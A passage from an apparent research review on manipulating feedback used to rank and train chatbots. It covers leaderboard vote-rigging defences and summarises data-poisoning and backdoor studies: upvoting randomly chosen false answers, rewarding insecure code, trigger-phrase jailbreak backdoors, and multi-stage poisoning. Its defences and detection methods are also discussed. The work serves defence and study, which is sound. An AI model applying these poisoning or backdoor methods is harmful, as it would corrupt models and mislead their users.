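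The other defence checks each vote separately, so spreading votes across many accounts does not help the attacker. It uses past results to predict each model's chance of winning and discards a vote if a strong favourite loses. Min and colleagues tried several thresholds for a strong favourite, from a 70% to a 90% chance of winning. At 70%, the strictest setting, their two methods of voting on every pair still raised the target models by an average of six and seven places respectively. At 90%, the gains were ten and nine places.

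This filter also damages honest data. Suppose A beats B in 750 of 1,000 honest comparisons. A filter set at 70% keeps A's 750 wins and discards all 250 of its losses, so A appears unbeatable. The filter also makes an underrated model's rating particularly hard to correct, because the site would discard the model's wins over much higher-ranked opponents. Keeping upsets but giving them less weight would reduce both problems but not remove them. Since the attack survived even the strictest filter, the benefit hardly seems worth the damage to honest data.

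### Caps, reputation and changes to the ranking formula

A cap on counted votes limits how much one account can affect the ranking. A site might accept unlimited votes but count only the first 20 from each account each month. This would barely affect casual users, but it would waste the effort of the most dedicated volunteers. Several papers recommend limits on activity, but none of the leaderboard studies discussed here measured how a cap on counted votes would affect an attack.

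Reputation systems give more weight to accounts with a good record. An operator could start each account with a low weight and increase it as the user's votes prove consistent with other people's. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* notes that reputation scores are a common defence in other voting systems, but it tests only the detection of suspicious voters, not reputation weighting.

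Reputation systems work poorly on model leaderboards because most visitors vote only a few times. Suppose a site ignores an account's first 50 votes and closes the account after 100. An attacker would need twice as many accounts and prompts, but an honest user who cast the average 3.5 votes would never affect the ranking. Basing reputation on agreement also penalises people with unusual tastes, as the likelihood test does. And an attacker can earn a good reputation by voting in line with the ranking for a while.

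Fleisig and colleagues propose looking for users whose votes always help the same model, since an honest person's votes should have mixed effects. They also suggest limiting how many comparisons people can view without voting, which would make it harder for attackers to wait for the target model to appear. They tested neither idea, and acknowledge that attackers could escape detection by working in a group or manipulating only some of their votes.

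None of these checks on voters would stop strategic prompting, because each vote is sincere. To counter it, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by language or subject and giving each group equal weight. The model in the earlier example, which wins 70% of comparisons in Hungarian and 45% in other languages, wins 47.5% overall if 100 of 1,000 prompts are in Hungarian. Adding 1,000 Hungarian prompts raises this to 58.75%. If the operator fixes the weight of each group, the extra prompts do not change the result.

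Giving every language equal weight would let an attacker gain a lot of influence with a few false votes in a rare language. If 40 languages each receive 2.5% of the total weight, a language with 20 votes will have as much influence as one with 20,000. On a site with 100,000 votes, each of those 20 would count as much as 125 unweighted votes. Weights based on each language's normal share of traffic would avoid this, as long as the operator set them using data from before the attack. Fleisig and colleagues have not tested either balanced weights or the more complex formula they propose for reducing the effect of clusters of similar prompts.

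They did test one change to the ranking formula, aimed at people who submit extra copies of models. It gives more weight to wins by strong models. A win by the model in rank r receives the weight

w = (1 − β) + β/r

where β sets the strength of the change. With β at 0.75, a win by the first-ranked model has a weight of 1 and a win by the tenth has a weight of 0.325. This setting reduced the largest gain from adding copies from 15 places to eight. The average of each model's best gain rose slightly, however, from 2.74 places to 2.81. At full strength, with β at 1, that average rose to 4.39.

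The new formula also changes the ranking even without an attack. At 0.75, about 40 of the 1,485 pairs among the 55 models would swap order. Fleisig and colleagues have not tested the formula against false votes. They do note that political scientists have found strategic voting less effective in Nauru, which uses a similar election method, than under Kiribati's Borda count.

### Limiting votes without identifying voters

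The operator must link each user's votes together before it can apply a cap or a likelihood test. On a chatbot site, this also links the user's prompts, which can reveal far more than the votes do. LMArena's privacy policy lists security features among the permitted uses of personal information. Users might reasonably accept this, but some with sensitive questions will stay away.

Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards from 2024, offers a way to limit people's activity without identifying them at each step. It separates the service that checks a user, called the issuer, from the site that accepts their tokens. One version uses a blind signature, which lets the issuer sign a token without seeing it:

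1. The user logs in to the issuer. Their browser picks a random token x and a random number r, and sends H(x) × r^e, where H is a hash function and e is part of the issuer's public key.
2. The issuer checks that the user has not reached the daily limit. It then raises the number to the power of its private key, d, and returns the result.
3. The two keys cancel each other's effect on r, so the result equals H(x)^d × r. The browser divides by r, leaving H(x)^d, which is a valid signature on x.
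4. The user submits x and the signature with a vote. The site checks the signature and records x so that nobody can use it again.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number. The issuer knows who logged in but never sees x, so the voting site can't match the x it receives to a login. If the issuer gives each account 20 tokens a day, each account can cast at most 20 votes a day. A proposed extension, anonymous rate-limited credentials, would let a browser obtain one credential and use it a fixed number of times without revealing that the uses came from the same person.

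The drawback is that the site can no longer compare one person's votes with each other, so it loses the likelihood test, reputation weights and the ability to remove all of an attacker's votes after discovering one. The limit is also per account, so someone who buys 1,000 accounts still gets 20,000 tokens a day. None of the leaderboard studies discussed here tested such a system.

As a compromise, the site could give each voter an anonymous pseudonym that lasts for a month. It could then link the votes made under each pseudonym and test them for suspicious patterns without learning the voter's name. This would restore much of the detection, but a month of linked prompts might still identify someone who mentioned their employer in one conversation and their illness in another. Shorter periods would protect privacy better, but the likelihood test would again miss most attackers because each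 pseudonym would have only a few votes.

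## Training experiments: what false feedback does to language models

A developer who fails to detect dishonest ratings may train a chatbot on them. Hillel and colleagues tested the effect by simulating an ordinary user, who can rate answers but not write them. Other researchers have let the attacker do more, such as change other people's labels or write the training text.

### Upvoting an answer the model gives half the time

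A user can't upvote a false statement unless the model makes it. So the attacker prompts the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs up if it picks the false one and a thumbs down if it picks the true one. In a stronger version, the prompt ends with an ordinary question whose answer the attacker wants to corrupt. Training then links the false statement to that question as well as to the instruction to choose at random.

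Feedback has the most effect when the model could have answered either way. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability p. An upvote on the false answer pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to 1 − p. A downvote on the true answer pushes it the same way with a strength proportional to p. The attacker gets to upvote with probability p and to downvote with probability 1 − p, so the average push per prompt is proportional to

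p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Each prompt has the largest effect when p, the probability that the model gives the false answer, is one half. The effect would be about one twenty-fifth as large if p were 1%, or if it were 99%, where there is little left to reinforce.

Models usually follow such prompts. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false statement 47% of the time, and GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time in 150 attempts. Zephyr-7B-beta gave it 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around it. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this step and did not train it.

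### What the 7B model learned

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The researchers then asked the trained model about the same subjects without the instruction to choose at random. One subject was the "wag", an invented animal that the attacker wanted the model to describe as real.

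| False content | Training method | Chosen over the true or safe answer | Appeared in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 51%, or 65% with the question added (5% before) | Model kept to its earlier answers |
| Financial news | KTO | 81% (34% before) | Model kept to its earlier answers |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |

A model guessing at random would pick the false claim 50% of the time, so the 51% result means that the model lost its strong preference for the truth, not that it came to prefer the false claim. The 65% result shows a real but modest preference for the false claim.

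The false-news test used claims such as a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500, an index of American shares. In a larger version, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues argue that the high starting rate makes their result conservative, because the attack had to work on a model that was already unreliable. But a model that is already uncertain may be easier to influence, so a test on questions it normally answers correctly would be more informative.

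False facts seldom appeared when the model wrote its own answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, it kept giving its earlier answers in every run, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. An ordinary user is unlikely to supply half of a chatbot's training feedback. People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so these results are a better guide to the practical danger than the multiple-choice ones.

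The comparison between the two kinds of question is imperfect because the researchers used different training settings for each. For open answers, they lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, and went through the data three times instead of once. They did this to keep the model from breaking down during training.

The exception is insecure code, where the attacker rewarded code that turned off the check that a website is genuine, which lets a third party intercept the connection. After training, 60% of the model's solutions to open programming tasks contained this flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between two things it can already do than to replace a fact it has learned. The flaw is a single setting in otherwise working code, so a programmer could easily copy it without noticing.

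The effects were much smaller under DPO, at 11% compared with 51% or 65% under KTO, and the false claim appeared in only 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects under the two methods comparable, but the result shows only that the attack is not unique to KTO, not that DPO is equally vulnerable.

The researchers also built the training examples with a script, using prepared answers and fixed labels. They measured separately how often models produce the false answer when asked to choose at random. The results therefore give some support to each half of the attack, but the experiment did not follow false ratings from a live chat through to a retrained model. Commercial developers may filter their feedback in ways the researchers could not test.

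### Attackers who can relabel or write examples

When Hillel and colleagues put the question and the false answer directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of open answers. It almost never repeated the falsehood in open answers when the attacker couldn't write whole examples, so that ability makes the attack much stronger. Most earlier studies gave the attacker this ability or a similar one.

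*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied an attack by a dishonest annotator, one of the people a developer pays to compare a model's answers. The annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The annotator wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger. Here, the secret word would make the finished model answer any harmful request.

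Poisoning 0.5% of the dataset, or 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt a reward model. On prompts with the secret word, it scored the safer answer higher in about 43% of pairs, down from 73%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

The annotator had to poison about 5% of the dataset, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, to carry the backdoor into the final chatbot. When the chatbot is trained, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the annotator can neither choose nor label the answers. If the language model rarely writes harmful answers, the corrupted reward model has few to reinforce. Poisoning 3% of the dataset was enough for an attack on a single harmful topic, but that attack had limited effect on other topics.

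Like a chatbot user, this annotator writes prompts and judges a model's answers. But the annotator's model has had no safety training, while a public chatbot would usually refuse a harmful request, leaving the user with nothing harmful to upvote. Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer does not check the labels, and they acknowledge that supplying 5% of the data might be impractical.

*RLHFPoison* (2023) tested an attack called RankPoison, which chooses the label flips in a dataset that would most lengthen a model's answers. These flips lengthened answers more than random flips did. RankPoison also slightly raised the model's score for safe behaviour, which random flips lowered, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the poisoned model was an improvement.

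Hillel and colleagues say that two other studies from 2024, *Best-of-Venom* and *PoisonBench*, also give the attacker this kind of privilege. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025), *PoisonBench* tested whether poisoned preferences could make a model mention a chosen brand or politician, or behave worse when given a trigger. Even small shares of poisoned data had an effect, and models often responded to variations of the trigger not in the training data.

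These results overstate what an ordinary user could do. Someone who writes the answers can make every example state the false claim in the form that trains the model best, and someone who can relabel a whole dataset can pick the most useful comparisons from tens of thousands. The older experiments are more relevant to hired annotators, compromised suppliers and employees with access to the data.

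### Poisoning several stages of training

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning follows, using either DPO or a reward model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on both stages.

The researchers' fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusals to harmful requests. In 90 of these examples (2%), they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The fine-tuned model complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase. Preference tuning on clean data then reduced this to nearly zero, which made the backdoor appear to be gone.

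It returned when they also flipped some labels in the preference data. These are their results for DPO on Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest of the four models:

| Poisoned refusals | Flipped preferences | Harmful answers to triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. The preferences came from the same collection of about 42,500 comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used. If Sanderson and colleagues used all of them, the attack on both stages needed about 450 poisoned examples to reach 100%, while the attack on preferences alone needed about 850.

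With PPO, neither attack worked alone, even with 5% of the preferences flipped. The two together worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. This seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr, whose 5% attack on preferences still worked after PPO. But they also included the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning, which may have helped, although they say the attack works without including it there.

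Clean training can still protect a model. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model, the backdoor from fine-tuning did not come back. Ordinary users normally can't edit fine-tuning examples, but if a developer reuses highly rated answers as examples to imitate, false ratings could affect both fine-tuning and the reward model.

These studies don't support a simple ranking of training methods. Sanderson and colleagues cite a finding by Pathmanathan and colleagues that DPO is more vulnerable to poisoning than PPO. Hillel's experiments suggest that DPO is less vulnerable than KTO, at least to an attack through ratings. The studies involved different attackers, models and goals, so a developer would need to test its own system.

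### Whether the number or the share matters

A chatbot with millions of users seems safer than one with thousands if an attacker must supply a fixed share of the feedback, but not if the attacker needs only a fixed number of examples.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found evidence that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays about the same as models get larger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

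They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the unpoisoned data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Hillel and colleagues also report that their attack depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Rando and Tramèr came to the opposite conclusion, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran PPO through it twice, the model saw about 2,550 poisoned prompts, counting repeats. The backdoor was still weaker than after one pass through data that was 5% poisoned, which contained only about 2,130. This suggests that the share matters more, but a model may also learn less from a repeated example than from a new one. In their other tests the dataset stayed the same size, so the number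 and the share always rose together.

Honest feedback may protect a model only when it concerns the same behaviour as the false feedback, as in the mathematical results on added comparisons. This would help reconcile these findings. If false feedback promoted a claim about the stock market, honest ratings of answers to the same question would contradict it, but ten thousand honest ratings of recipes and cover letters would not.

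The design of the experiments fits this explanation. In their fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues always included as many correct refusals as poisoned examples. The data they increased a hundredfold was harmless and unrelated, so the poisoned share of the relevant examples stayed at one half. Rando and Tramèr used comparisons collected to make a model less harmful, so most of the clean examples taught the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Hillel and colleagues took their clean feedback from a general dataset that presumably contained very little about wags or invented financial news.

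If this is right, an attacker would find it hardest to change answers to common questions that many honest people rate. A small company, a rare medicine or a little-used programming library would be an easier target, because a few dozen false ratings might be all the feedback the model's developer has on it. None of the experiments here tested this directly by adding honest feedback on the attacked subject.

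Souly's results from training models from scratch may not carry over to votes. The attacker in those experiments wrote complete documents containing a trigger that appeared nowhere else, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later stages of training. A user who wants to change the answer to an ordinary question has no such trigger and must overcome what the model has already learned about the subject.

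### Defences that researchers have tested

Besides robust losses and trimming, developers can inspect what a reward model has learned. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. One feature, for example, responded to harmful or discriminatory text. For each of 16,384 features, they calculated

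s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ is the feature's total activity in preferred answers and h⁻ its total in rejected ones. The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature with a score far from zero helps to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety, and kept 32.

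They used these features to find comparisons in which the preferred answer looked no safer than the rejected one. Removing the most suspicious 4% of about 102,000 comparisons raised the smaller reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. Removing the most suspicious 10% helped less, probably because it also removed useful comparisons.

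These are small gains on ordinary noisy data, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether the method finds deliberately planted poison. It also targets only safety problems, so it would probably miss a false claim about an animal or a share price. The method can also help an attacker with access to the dataset. Flipping the 5% of labels that contributed most to safety cut the smaller model's safety score to 71.8, while its score for ordinary chat rose slightly.

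Filtering by similarity did badly in another test. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned the questions in a benchmark, a standard test of models. A simulated developer used a language model to write new training examples from the questions, then removed any that closely resembled the originals. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time. Developers use this filter to keep test questions out of training data, not to find poison, so the result mainly shows that rewriting poisoned data and removing near-copies does not make it safe.

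Further training on clean data doesn't reliably erase the effects of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, but the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Clean preference tuning almost completely suppressed the backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues planted, but later poisoning could revive them.

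### Proposed defences

Hillel and colleagues call for stronger defences against false feedback but did not test any. The measures below follow from how their attack works, but they were not tested against that attack in any of the experiments above.

A developer could discard ratings of answers that the prompt dictated. In the false-fact attacks, the model copied its answer from the prompt almost word for word, so a program could flag conversations where the prompt and answer largely overlap. It would also flag honest requests to proofread a letter or quote a passage, but losing some of those ratings might be acceptable. The insecure-code attack would be much harder to catch this way, because its prompts named one setting and the model wrote the rest. A language model could instead judge whether each prompt tells the chatbot what to answer. Looking for a fixed phrase would not be enough,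 because the attack worked about equally well with several wordings.

Screening for harmful prompts would remove much of the praise for unsafe answers that Liu and colleagues found, but a question about a wag or the S&P 500 is harmless in itself and would pass. The screen also needs adjusting for each site. In WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot conversations, the prompts that drew praise were of higher quality than average. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, they had the lowest quality, and many were attempts to make the model break its safety rules.

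Limiting each account to five examples per training round would do little where accounts are cheap. The 100 examples in the false-news test would require 20 accounts, which would cost only $10 at the price assumed earlier. A developer could also limit the ratings it uses on each subject. If it used at most 20 on any one question, buying more accounts would not help the attacker. This cap is well below the 100 examples at which Hillel and colleagues first found a statistically significant effect. However, honest feedback on popular questions would also count for less, which might make the attack easier, because honest ratings on a subject protect it against false ones.

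Holding feedback for a few weeks before training gives the operator time to find dishonest accounts and allows false news to become obviously false. Reviewing a random sample during this time might not reveal much. In a batch of 10,100 examples with 100 poisoned ones, a reviewer who read 200 would see about two, and could easily dismiss them as odd conversations. Sorting the batch by subject first would put the 100 examples next to each other, making the pattern much clearer. However, holding feedback would mean the chatbot took longer to improve from honest complaints.

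Developers can also test a model after training and before release. General tests are not enough, since Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%, when Hillel and colleagues wrote false facts directly into its training data. A better test would compare the old and new models on the subjects in the latest feedback, and it should ask each question many times. If a false claim appears in 16% of answers, asking once will miss it 84% of the time, but asking 20 times will miss it only 3% of the time. If the claim appears in 5% of answers, asking 20 times will still miss it 36% of the time.

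Backdoors are harder to test for because the developer doesn't know the trigger, which may not even be a particular word. Abbas and colleagues trained models on toxic answers to prompts in African American Vernacular English. The models then gave more toxic answers to prompts in that dialect, but their answers to the same prompts in standard English changed relatively little. A test written entirely in standard English would have missed most of the damage. The results of Sanderson and colleagues also suggest repeating tests after each training stage, since a model that passes a test may still contain a backdoor that later training can revive.

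If a developer discovers false feedback after release, deleting it from the dataset does not change the model. The developer has to return to a version saved before that feedback arrived and train again without it. For each example, the developer needs a record of the impression and account it came from, when it arrived, and which training runs used it. The record should also cover indirect uses, because if a reward model learned from the false ratings, any chatbot trained with its scores may need retraining too.

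Zephyr's training took less than an hour on one processor, but retraining a large commercial model could take far more computing time. A developer might therefore correct a minor false claim with new examples and save full retraining for serious cases. To protect users' privacy, it could delete the record of which account supplied each example after a few months but keep the example's batch number. Removing one of 50 equal batches would discard 2% of the data, most of it from honest users.
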